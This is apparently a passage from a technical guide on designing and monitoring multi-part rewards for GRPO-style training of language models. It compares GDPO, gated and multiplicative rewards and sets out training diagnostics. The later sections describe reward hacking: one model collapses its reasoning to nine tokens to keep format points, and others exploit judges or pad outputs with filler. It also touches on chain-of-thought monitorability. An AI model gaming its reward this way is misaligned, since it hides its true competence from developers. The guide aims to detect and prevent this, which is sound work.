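With a weighted sum, GRPO normalises only the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show what this loses, using a group of two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, such as correctness and format. Each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

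| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GRPO gives all three groups the same advantages. GDPO gives a rollout that scores higher on both rewards twice the advantage of one that scores higher on only one. In the last row, both rollouts earn one of the rewards, so only the other reward affects their advantages.

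GDPO then normalises the sums across the whole batch (all the groups in one training step), so that advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this step, some of the researchers' runs failed to converge.

GDPO doesn't preserve every difference between rollouts. If one of two rollouts has the right answer without the tags and the other has the tags without the right answer, both totals are 1 and GRPO gives both an advantage of 0. GDPO does the same at equal weights. Liu and colleagues give a similar example in which three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. At equal weights, the two sets of advantages are opposites and cancel, contrary to their claim that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. Only unequal weights separate these rollouts, and they would also do so under GRPO.

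### The scaling trap

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, as the earlier example of a 0.01 length deduction showed. Two right answers with rewards of 1 and 0.99 get advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, the same as a right answer and a wrong one would get. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

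Yes-or-no rewards limit how much the scaling varies from group to group. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that with eight rollouts and a single 0-or-1 reward, it varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such limit. The paper trains a model to recommend items that people have named, and recommending an item that only one of 40 people named can earn the same advantage as recommending one that all 40 named. The paper calls this a worst case, though one of its runs with fractional rewards did diverge.

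GDPO fixes half of the problem. It applies the weight after normalising, so a length weight of 0.01 shrinks the advantages in the example to about 0.007 before the batch step. But it still discards the size of the length difference. With a continuous length score, answers of 400 and 410 tokens get the same gap in advantage from length as answers of 400 and 4,000. This happens in every group under GDPO, but only when nothing else in the group varies under GRPO.

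In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show formally that, on each prompt, GDPO in effect divides a reward's weight by its standard deviation in the group. They suspect that GDPO gave too much weight to noise in their own runs, where the length scores of acceptable outputs ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76. A yes-or-no length score, such as 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens, avoids most of the problem.

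### Dropping the division

Without the division, the two right answers get advantages of +0.005 and −0.005, while a right and a wrong answer get +0.5 and −0.5. Totals of 0 and 2 also produce advantages twice as large as totals of 0 and 1. Removing the division therefore fixes both the trap and the GDPO example.

Removing the division by the standard deviation leaves two problems. Rollouts that earn different rewards but the same total are still treated the same, and a reward with a wide range outweighs one with a narrow range. Liu and colleagues ran into the second problem when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward from 0 to 1. Without the division, correctness rose about as high as it did under GDPO, but the model never learned the format. None of its test outputs were valid, compared with 76 percent under ordinary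 GRPO. A likely reason is that the division, which can exaggerate trivial length differences, had also been magnifying format differences in groups where the tool calls were equally good.

The choice of normalisation matters much less when the reward is a single yes-or-no score. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested four changes to GRPO's normalisation on grade-school maths with a 1-billion-parameter model, and the final accuracies were all within four points of each other.

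A compromise is to subtract the group's average but divide by the spread of the whole batch. A 0.01 difference then stays small compared with the difference between right and wrong answers, and the overall size of the updates stays steady. A reward with a narrow range still has little effect, so the developer has to consider the ranges when choosing the weights.

### Why a larger weight often fails

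When a model's answers become shorter but less accurate, giving correctness more weight often doesn't help on hard problems. Suppose the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time and each group has 16 rollouts. In 44 percent of groups every answer is wrong, so correctness cancels out of the advantage whatever its weight. Length still varies, so the short wrong answers become more likely. Lowering the length weight doesn't help in these groups either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels that weight too.

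*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that if a well-formatted wrong answer scores above a badly formatted one, the model tends to exploit the format reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format.

The primary objective can be the easier one to learn. *SAW* (2026) trained a model on tool calls with equal weights on correctness and format, and the correctness score levelled off quickly while the format score kept changing. A short trial run shows which score rises first.

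Gating the length reward on correctness solves the problem in all-wrong groups, because their length scores are then all 0.

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The length reward was 1 for an output of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight for correctness at 1 and varied the weight for length. Each cell gives accuracy on AIME 2024, followed by the share of outputs over 4,000 tokens:

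| Length weight | GRPO, no gate | GDPO, no gate | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Before training, the model was 55.4 percent accurate and exceeded the length limit 85.6 percent of the time. None of the eight runs without a gate reached that accuracy. Cutting the length weight to a quarter raised the share of overlong outputs by only a little, less than four points, while gating raised it much more. Every gated GDPO run was more accurate than the untrained model.

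In the table, gating helps most clearly when combined with GDPO, and it isn't always better. With GRPO, a weight of 0.25 and a gate at full weight both gave 53.3 percent, but the gated model went over the limit six times as often. Liu and colleagues also find that changing the weights has more predictable effects once the gate is in place. That holds for GRPO, where overlong outputs rise steadily as the weight falls, but for GDPO on this test, nearly all the change comes between 1.0 and 0.75.

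### How much GDPO gains

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question, and averaged the results over five runs. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. It formatted 80.7 percent of its outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points higher in accuracy and 0.6 points higher in format with GDPO than with GRPO.

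For maths, they trained three models with the ungated length reward. These are the AIME 2024 results, again with the share of overlong outputs:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

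GDPO scored 6.3 points higher than GRPO on the smallest model and 2.3 points higher on Qwen3-4B. All three models lost accuracy in exchange for shorter answers, so these figures show how much less GDPO lost. On some easier tests, GDPO improved on the original model. On AMC, for example, it raised the smallest model's score from 62.0 to 69.0 percent. GRPO's correctness reward on that model started to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

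For coding, the 7-billion-parameter model received a reward for the share of tests its code passed, and a length reward only if the code passed all of them. GDPO's pass rates on four test sets were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's outputs broke the length limit less often and had fewer bugs.

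Other teams have found smaller and less consistent gains from GDPO. Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calls, with secondary rewards gated on accuracy. With two rewards, GRPO scored 0.479 on held-out questions and GDPO scored 0.474. With three, GDPO led by 0.446 to 0.397, and with four they were level again. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combined seven rewards for code. Averaged over four tests, GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 points of each other on three small models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on a 7-billion-parameter model. Both teams proposed rivals to GDPO, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors did.

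The idea behind GDPO has more support than any single figure. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already found that GRPO tends to optimise one objective at the expense of the others, and it reweights each reward by its variance. In *Two is better than one* (2026), normalising two rewards separately kept a model's accuracy at its peak, while adding them before normalising let accuracy drift down. GDPO is a reasonable choice when rewards have very different ranges, but it will probably help less if correctness and the secondary scores are all 0 or 1.

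GDPO also can't enforce a hard rule. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, points out that a rollout with a safety violation can still get a positive advantage if its other scores are high enough. A constraint that must always hold therefore needs a gate.

### Multiplying the scores

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained vision-language models to decide whether a question needs reasoning, reason if it does, and answer. Their reward is

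```
reward = 0.9 × (judgement × reasoning × answer) + 0.1 × format
```

The judgement score is 1 if the model's decision to reason or not matches a label for the question's difficulty. The reasoning score is the average of three yes-or-no verdicts from a judge model: whether the logic holds, whether the facts match the image and the question, and whether the answer follows. The answer score checks correctness. Here are four well-formatted outputs under this rule and under a plain average of the three main scores:

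| Output | Judgement | Reasoning | Answer | Average | SAIL-RL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right answer, one reasoning check failed | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Lucky guess on a hard question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Wrong answer, one reasoning check failed | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

Under the average, the wrong answer scores higher than the lucky guess, and both receive a fair part of the reward. Shu and colleagues call their product a "logical AND gate" because an output needs all three parts to receive more than the 0.1 for format. Format is kept outside the product, so a badly formatted output can lose at most a tenth of the reward.

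An 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.4 percent on MathVision, a test of maths with images, when trained on the product of the scores, and 46.1 percent when trained on their average. Training on the product also led by 3.1 and 2.3 points on two other tests. Training on the average did slightly worse than rewarding the answer alone, which gave 47.3 percent on MathVision. Adding a reasoning score can therefore be worse than leaving it out if the model can earn it without solving the problem.

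Asking the judge for yes-or-no verdicts also beat asking for scores between 0 and 1 by 2.1 to 4.4 points. Shu and colleagues say this is because a judge can't reliably tell 0.7 from 0.8.

A reward can combine multiplication with a format check. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) multiplies the answer's score by a factor based on the answer's length if the format is correct, and otherwise gives a reward of −2. *Mags-RL* (2026), which trains a model to zoom into images, multiplies the answer's score by 1 if the format is correct and by 0 if it isn't.

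### The price of gates and products

Early in training, multiplying the scores has the same weakness as a strict format pattern, because full marks are rare. If a model gets each of three parts right 30 percent of the time, independently, only 20 percent of groups of eight rollouts contain one with all three right. In practice, a rollout that gets one part right is usually more likely to get the others right, so full marks are more common than this. Shu and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 400,000 worked examples and removed problems that were trivial or unsolvable.

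Partial credit is the usual alternative. Hu and colleagues give a program small rewards for correct formatting, valid syntax and compiling, a larger one for running, and 0.60 for passing every test. A program can also earn up to 0.30 for resembling a reference solution and, if it passes, up to 0.20 for speed. A passing program always scores higher than a failing one, since it gets at least 1.00 and a failing program gets at most 0.70.

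Partial credit has its own drawback. Mistral, a French AI company, tested it while developing its first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025). When Mistral rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, instead of all or nothing, it discarded only a third as much data for lack of variation in the rewards. But after 250 training steps, the model scored 2 percent lower on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Mistral suspects that partial credit misled the model by rewarding incorrect programs.

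A faulty check is a more serious problem for gates and products, because it can wipe out everything else. Take two right and two wrong answers, with 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format, and suppose the format check wrongly rejects the second right answer:

| How format counts | Right | Right, wrongly rejected | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the reward | +0.96 | +0.76 | −0.86 |
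| As a gate on the whole reward | +1.49 | −0.64 | −0.43 |

With the gate, training discourages the rejected right answer more than the wrong ones. Errors also accumulate across checks. If the reward multiplies five checks and each independently rejects 5 percent of good outputs, about 23 percent of good outputs score 0. A check that can set the reward to 0 therefore needs more testing than one that only adds a few points, and a noisy judge is a poor choice for such a check.

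A gated score can also duplicate its gate. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the gated format score was 1 exactly when accuracy was above zero, so its weight of 0.5 was extra weight on getting at least part of the call right. On maths problems, they tried a method that corrects for such overlap, but it gave the score with the smaller weight a negative one, and the average format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. Merging near-identical scores is simpler and safer than correcting for their overlap.

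### Magistral's published reward

Mistral's reward for Magistral combines a gate with small additions. The company published all of its values:

```
format broken                        reward = 0, and grading stops
format correct                       0.1
answer correct                       + 0.9
question, reasoning and answer
  all in the same language           + 0.1
length                               from 0 down to − 0.1 near the limit
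```

To pass the format check, an output must open with a think tag and contain exactly one pair of think tags. A maths answer must be in a box, and a program must be in a code block that names its language. A rule-based verifier compares maths answers with the reference. Programs must pass 20 randomly chosen tests, each within four seconds, and every rollout in the group gets the same 20. The length term is *DAPO*'s soft penalty at a tenth of its usual size. A small classifier identifies the languages after formulas and program text are removed.

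| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, one language, well below the limit | 1.10 |
| Right, one language, halfway through the penalty zone | 1.05 |
| Right, mixed languages | 1.00 |
| Wrong, one language | 0.20 |
| Wrong, mixed languages | 0.10 |
| Right, but the format is broken | 0 |

The lowest reward for a well-formatted right answer is 0.9 and the highest for a wrong one is 0.2, so the secondary terms can't outweigh correctness. But a right answer without its box scores below any ordinary wrong answer. This is acceptable only because Mistral started from a capable model and specified the format in the prompt.

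Mistral also avoided the scaling problem by subtracting the group's average reward and then dividing by the spread of the advantages in a minibatch. Suppose four answers are right but one mixes languages, so the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0. GRPO, which divides by the group's own spread, would give the last answer an advantage of −1.5. Mistral's version would give it −0.19 if the minibatch spread is 0.4. In Mistral's own tests, scaling by group, scaling by minibatch and not scaling at all made no significant difference, so this precaution may matter less when correctness dominates the reward.

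Trained with this reward and no worked examples of reasoning, Mistral Medium 3 improved from 26.8 to 73.6 percent on AIME 2024. The result shows that the combination works at scale, but not how much each term contributed. The model also kept to the user's language, but it scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower on translated versions of the test than in English.

### A composite reward for a tool-using assistant

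Suppose a developer is training an assistant to answer questions that require looking something up, such as yesterday's exchange rate. The reward could be

```
if the output can't be parsed:   reward = 0
otherwise:                       reward = 0.1 + 0.1 × call

+ correct × (0.6 + 0.15 × supported + 0.05 × brief)
```

Every score is 0 or 1. "Call" means that the tool call ran without an error, and "correct" that the answer matches the reference. "Supported" is a judge's verdict on whether the answer follows from what the tool returned, and "brief" means that the output stayed within its token budget. The judge and the length check can't help a wrong answer, and an error in either costs at most 0.15. Here are four rollouts that all parse:

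| Rollout | Call | Correct | Supported | Brief | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: looks up the rate and reports it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B: the same, but over budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| C: skips the tool and guesses correctly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D: looks up the rate but misreads it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The next table compares the advantages with those from simpler ways of combining the same four scores. The GDPO row leaves out the final batch step:

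| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | +1.31 | +0.26 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Product of all four | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| GDPO, equal weights | +2.37 | +0.37 | −1.37 | −1.37 |
| Composite reward | +0.75 | +0.61 | +0.07 | −1.43 |

The equal sum and GDPO treat the lucky guess and the wrong answer the same, and the product discourages a sound answer because it runs over budget. The composite reinforces both sound answers, barely reinforces the guess and discourages the wrong answer.

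These advantages use GRPO's usual scaling. In a later group of four sound answers, two of them over budget, the 0.05 for brevity would therefore produce advantages of plus and minus 0.87. If the developer instead divides by the spread of the whole batch, and that spread is 0.35, the advantages shrink to plus and minus 0.07.

With batch scaling, however, the reward for a working tool call is also weak, at a sixth of the basic reward for correctness. The format reward had the same ratio to the correctness reward in the runs where Liu and colleagues dropped the scaling, and the model never learned the format in those runs. The developer should therefore teach the tags and the call syntax by supervised fine-tuning first, or give the call a larger weight early on.

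C's guess is also harmless only when the other answers in its group score well. If the other three were wrong and scored 0.20 each, C's advantage under GRPO would be +1.5. If guesses are common, the developer can give the correctness reward only to rollouts with a working call, which lowers C's reward to 0.10. This condition makes it more important to leave out rollouts in which the server timed out.

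## Watching a training run for distortion

A reward function can score every hand-written example correctly and still go wrong after thousands of updates. Total reward doesn't reliably show when this happens, because it rises whether the model is getting better at the task or only at satisfying the checks. To tell the two apart, a developer or auditor needs measurements from before training and a log that records each component of the reward separately.

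### Before the first update

Take a few hundred prompts and sample about eight outputs for each from the untrained model, with the real chat template and length limit. Then run the full reward function on them and record:

- the share of outputs that pass each tag check, and the share whose answer the extractor can read
- the length of the reasoning and of the answer text, separately for right and wrong answers, with percentiles as well as averages
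- the judge's scores, and how much they vary within a group

Save the outputs too. If someone thinks of a new measure at step 2,000, they can still calculate its value at step 0.

The same outputs help predict which way length will drift. The useful measure is the correlation between length and reward across each prompt's outputs, averaged over the prompts. If this average is negative, training will probably favour shorter outputs at first, even without a length term. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, calculated it from 1,000 outputs for each of 100 problems. They found that pooling all the outputs into one correlation can give a very different value, because the pooled figure includes differences between prompts, which GRPO ignores.

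### What to log at every step

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's training code, lists the metrics the library records, including the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, the share of truncated outputs, and output lengths with and without the truncated ones. The listed metrics don't separate output length for right and wrong answers, or for reasoning and answer text, so the developer has to add both breakdowns.

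The first split, between correct and wrong answers, matters because correct answers tend to be shorter, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in models with and without reinforcement learning. Suppose correct answers average 2,000 tokens and wrong ones 6,000. If accuracy rises from 40 to 70 percent, the overall average falls from 4,400 to 3,200 tokens, even though neither kind of answer has become shorter.

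Plotting each reward separately can show a problem that isn't visible in the total. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques, with a process reward for resembling human critiques and a separate outcome reward. Late in training, the process reward rose, the outcome reward fell and outputs became very long, because the model was repeating the same critique. If, for example, the process reward had risen from 0.5 to 0.8 and the outcome reward had fallen from 0.7 to 0.5, the total would have risen from 1.2 to 1.3.

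Average length can also hide changes in the shortest outputs. In *ExpThink* (2026), average length fell from about 8,000 to 6,300 tokens over 55 steps, while the length of the shortest correct answer so far for each prompt, averaged over prompts, fell from about 5,500 to 1,000. *ExpThink* takes this as evidence that the model quickly learned to be concise. But a running minimum can never rise, and it falls as more answers are sampled even if the model doesn't change, as long as its answers vary in length. Length percentiles for the current batch avoid this problem.

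Metrics with the same name can differ between libraries. Hugging Face calculates `reward_std` over the whole batch, while swift, another training library, calculates it within each group and averages the results. If one group of four scores 1 throughout and another scores 0 throughout, the first method gives about 0.5 and the second gives 0. Only the second shows that GRPO has nothing to learn from. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for diffusion models, treats zero spread in more than half the groups, if it persists, as a sign of saturation or badly chosen difficulty. A falling average spread usually gives an earlier warning.

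Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's token predictions are, is also worth logging. Low values can indicate collapse or overconfidence, according to a textbook chapter from Manning. The training loss is less useful because GRPO's loss can rise, fall or oscillate in a healthy run, as von Csefalvay writes in *The post-training instrument cluster*.

Each training step uses different prompts, so OpenAI warns against comparing training rewards directly between steps and recommends the validation reward as the steadier measure. But the validation reward is also noisy when it is averaged over few samples. The token counts in OpenAI's example log imply that its validation reward of 0.675 comes from 20 samples. If each sample scored 0 or 1, the standard error would be about 0.10.

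Someone also has to read outputs. Every 50 steps or so, they should generate answers to the same 30 prompts and compare them with the answers from step 0. If a fault affects one output in ten, 30 outputs have a 96 percent chance of including at least one example. They should also read the highest-scoring rollouts from the current batch, because a successful exploit will be common among them.

### A run that ended in nine tokens

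In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. The model had to reason in think tags and then give a label. A correct label added 3 points to the reward and a wrong one subtracted 3. The think tags and the "Answer:" marker each added 0.5 if present and subtracted 0.5 if missing.

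In one run, the researchers trained the original model directly with *DAPO*'s algorithm. As training approached step 24,000, outputs grew sharply longer and reward dropped. Output length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while reward recovered to about its earlier level. The model had stopped reasoning and wrote only the label and what it needed to earn the format reward.

The published curves show total reward and output length. The table below reconstructs what fuller logs might have contained. It assumes that 80 percent of finished outputs have the right label and that, during the surge, half of all outputs hit the 3,600-token limit and lose both format points. The first two lengths in the fifth row are also invented.

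| | Before the surge | During the surge | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated outputs | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Correctness reward | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| Format reward | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Total reward | +2.8 | −0.6 | +2.8 |
| Average output | 500 tokens | 2,550 tokens | 9 tokens |
| Text inside the think tags | about 490 tokens | about 2,540 tokens | none |

Someone watching only the total reward would see a temporary dip. The separate rewards also return to their old values, so logging them isn't enough here without also logging output lengths. During the surge, the share of truncated outputs would show that reward was falling because outputs didn't finish. Afterwards, a perfect format score with no text inside the tags reveals the fault, and reading a single sample would confirm it.

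The surge probably helped cause the collapse. Once long outputs were losing points, any short output in the same group had a large positive advantage, whether or not it contained reasoning. The task didn't penalize dropping the reasoning either. The same model reached 77.1 percent accuracy when trained by supervised fine-tuning to give only the label, which was higher than any version that was supposed to reason.

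Mule and colleagues then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for drifting from the original model. The new model repeated three or four sentences before giving its label, but a plot of response length would have made the fix look successful.

Fine-tuning on a small set of worked reasoning examples before reinforcement learning was more successful. After this warm-up, DAPO produced coherent reasoning. With Dr. GRPO, the reasoning still shrank during training, often to superficial claims like one idea being "more recent", even when neither description gave a date. Both models scored 71.35 percent on the test, so the difference in their reasoning didn't show up in their accuracy.

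Reasoning can also disappear gradually. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), explanations shrank steadily from about 250 words to fewer than 50 when the reward covered only the final label. An alarm for sudden changes would miss this, so the log should also record how far each value is from the baseline.

Shorter reasoning isn't always worse. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) used a language model to classify the reasoning on AIME 2024 as outputs became shorter. Backtracking declined, but the shares of verification, enumeration and subgoal setting stayed about the same. Classifying saved samples in the same way can show what a model has stopped doing as its outputs get shorter.

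### Shortening under log-probability rewards

Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw reasoning almost disappear in training with a reward that had no length term. The reward was the log-probability that the model assigned to a reference answer after writing its own reasoning. This reward can score long answers, such as proofs, that a program can't easily check.

On proofs, the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model shrank from 474 tokens to nine, about five of which were formatting. The model then predicted the reference proofs exactly as well as a model fine-tuned on them without reasoning. On maths problems with short answers, the reasoning shortened at first, but its length later recovered.

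The correlation test described above explains why length began to decline. In the untrained model, shorter reasoning correlated with a higher log-probability for the correct answer on both maths and proofs. The test doesn't explain why length recovered on only one of them, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation.

They tried to prevent the collapse in three ways:

- A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model preserved the reasoning, but the model predicted the reference answers less well.
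- A penalty for each token below a minimum length had the same result. They tried minimums from 100 to 500 tokens.
- Fine-tuning the model to predict answers after its own reasoning kept the length at 100 to 200 tokens, but the result only matched fine-tuning without reasoning.

Useful long reasoning may take longer to learn. The researchers cite another team that trained for about ten times as long with a related reward and eventually beat ordinary fine-tuning. A long answer may also give the model room to do the work internally as it writes. In either case, the reasoning wasn't yet helping with the proofs, so dropping it was a reasonable response to the reward. A developer who sees this pattern should check whether the reasoning improves the score at all before adding a term to lengthen it.

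### Comparisons that isolate one term

The basic control is to repeat the run without the reward term being tested. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) compared runs with and without a penalty for overly short responses. Without the penalty, responses became steadily shorter while the accuracy reward improved. Someone reading only the penalised run's logs couldn't have told that the penalty was making a difference.

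The two runs should start from the same checkpoint, use the same data and number of steps, and each be repeated with more than one random seed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on correctness with two seeds and report 38.3 percent accuracy, plus or minus 2.4 points. With that much variation, a three-point difference between one run with the reward term and one without it could easily be chance.

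A short training run with only one reward term shows the easiest way for the model to earn it. A format-only run with Mule and colleagues' reward might have exposed the empty think block long before step 24,000. A single-term run also gives a baseline for judging the gain from the full reward, as does a run on random rewards.

The last comparison needs human readers or a judge model that didn't supply the reward, preferably one from another model family. The judges see outputs from before and after training for the same prompts, in random order and without labels. If neither version is better, they will prefer the earlier one about 50 times in 100, with a standard error of 5. Preferring it 60 times suggests that training made the outputs worse, and 65 times is strong evidence that it did.

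### Detecting a five-point fall in accuracy

Suppose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent. If each model answers a different random set of questions, the usual formula for the number of questions is

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05²
  ≈ 1,090 for each model
```

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. Testing both models on the same questions needs fewer, because only questions whose result changes count:

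```
n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of results that change − fall²) / fall²
```

If 10 percent of answers go from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, 15 percent change and n is about 460. Here are the numbers for other falls from 80 percent:

| Fall | Different questions, for each model | Same questions, 15% of results change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 110 |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 460 |
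| 1 point | 25,600 | 11,800 |

OpenAI's limit of 1,000 test examples is enough to detect a five-point fall if both models answer the same questions, but AIME's 30 problems are too few. The 869 test pairs in Mule and colleagues' study are enough overall, but not when divided into small subsets. On one subset of six pairs, one of their models scored 17 percent and two scored 100 percent.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) picks the checkpoint with the shortest outputs among those whose validation score has dropped by no more than one point. The rule is clear, but few validation sets can detect a one-point drop. Choosing among many checkpoints also favours those that scored well by chance, so the chosen model needs a final test on new questions.

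### Matching a warning sign to its cause

The same curve can have different causes. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), outputs became too long both when the length reward had less weight than accuracy and when it had more. The paper attributes the second case to a mismatch in scale that let accuracy dominate anyway. Overlong outputs therefore don't establish that the length reward needs more weight, so a short test should come before any change to the reward.

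| Warning sign | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward recovers from a dip but reasoning length doesn't | The format check accepts an empty think block | Delete the reasoning from good outputs and score them again |
| Average length falls, but right and wrong answers keep their lengths | More answers are right | Recalculate the average with the baseline accuracy |
| Correct answers shrink without a length term | The loss favours short answers, or reasoning doesn't help | Run briefly with a loss that divides by a constant, and test answers without reasoning |
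| Outputs and the truncated share both grow | Loops, or a reward for length | Measure repetition and read the ends of the longest outputs |
| Length meets a minimum but samples look thin | Filler | Remove repeated sentences and blank lines, then count again |
| Reasoning shrinks while answers grow | The length term counts only the think block | Run briefly with a term that counts the whole output |
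| One reward rises while another falls | The model is exploiting the rising one | Read the outputs that score highest on it |
| The judge's score rises but a second judge's doesn't | The model is exploiting the judge's mistakes | Ask people to compare old and new outputs blind |
| Most groups have no spread in reward | Problems are too easy or too hard, or a check is broken | Look at accuracy for each prompt and read raw outputs |

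For the third row, TRL has a setting, `loss_type="dr_grpo"`, that divides by a constant. Hugging Face notes that *DAPO*'s version of the loss reduces the length bias but doesn't eliminate it.

### Stopping, rolling back and changing a term

It is best to write the rules before training starts, when nobody has a promising reward curve to defend. These thresholds are starting points to adjust against the baseline. Pause the run and read samples if

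- the median reasoning length of correct answers falls below half its baseline
- more than 10 percent of outputs hit the length limit, or the share doubles
- more than half the groups have no spread in reward for several checks in a row
- a secondary reward keeps rising while correctness or a second judge's score falls

Training can resume if the samples look sound. If they confirm a fault, the better restart point is a checkpoint from before the first warning sign. In Mule and colleagues' run, that would be a checkpoint from before outputs began to grow longer, because the model was already producing runaway outputs just before the final collapse.

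Repairing the reward and continuing the same run often won't work. After the nine-token collapse, no rollout contained any reasoning, so none would have earned a new bonus for reasoning, and the bonus would have had no effect on training. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trained models to explain charts, describes a similar problem. A reward for longer reasoning led to strings of blank lines and repetition, and in some runs the model never recovered. The developers changed the reward to give half marks at 100 tokens, full marks at a higher threshold, and nothing for more than five newlines in a row.

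Rolling back a run requires a good checkpoint. OpenAI's service keeps the three with the highest validation reward, but those may be the worst ones if the model has learned to exploit the reward. Pausing a job also saves a checkpoint, so a customer can pause at regular intervals to save checkpoints regardless of score.

When changing a reward term mid-run, it's best to change only one thing. Mule and colleagues added the penalty for short responses and strengthened the drift penalty together, so their result doesn't show which change led to the repeated sentences. Continuing the old version for about 100 steps from the checkpoint where the new one starts provides a control. It also helps to score some saved outputs with both reward functions, because a jump in the curve at the change may only reflect a new scale.

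The run should stop when correctness and the independent judge's score have levelled off and only the format or length reward is still improving. If the same fault returns after a second rollback, the reward function needs rewriting before any more training.

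## Testing whether the reasoning can still be relied on

A length term can make a model's reasoning less useful to the people who read it without affecting accuracy or format. A bank may read the reasoning to learn which facts about a customer influence its model's decisions. For this, the reasoning must be faithful, meaning that the chain of thought reflects what determines the answers. A safety team may read it to catch a model that changes its answers to please a user. That requires monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model.

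Length terms could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor because they reward leaving text out. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) lists them among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. Results from studies that have tested this conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

### Predicting the answer to a similar question

Researchers can't directly observe what determines a model's answer, so they test faithfulness through behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. Their test runs like this:

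1. Ask the model a question, such as whether a patient with certain features has heart disease, and record its answer and explanation.
2. Find a similar question, such as one about a patient who differs in one or two features.
3. Show a second language model, the predictor, the original question and answer, and ask it to guess how the first model will answer the similar question.
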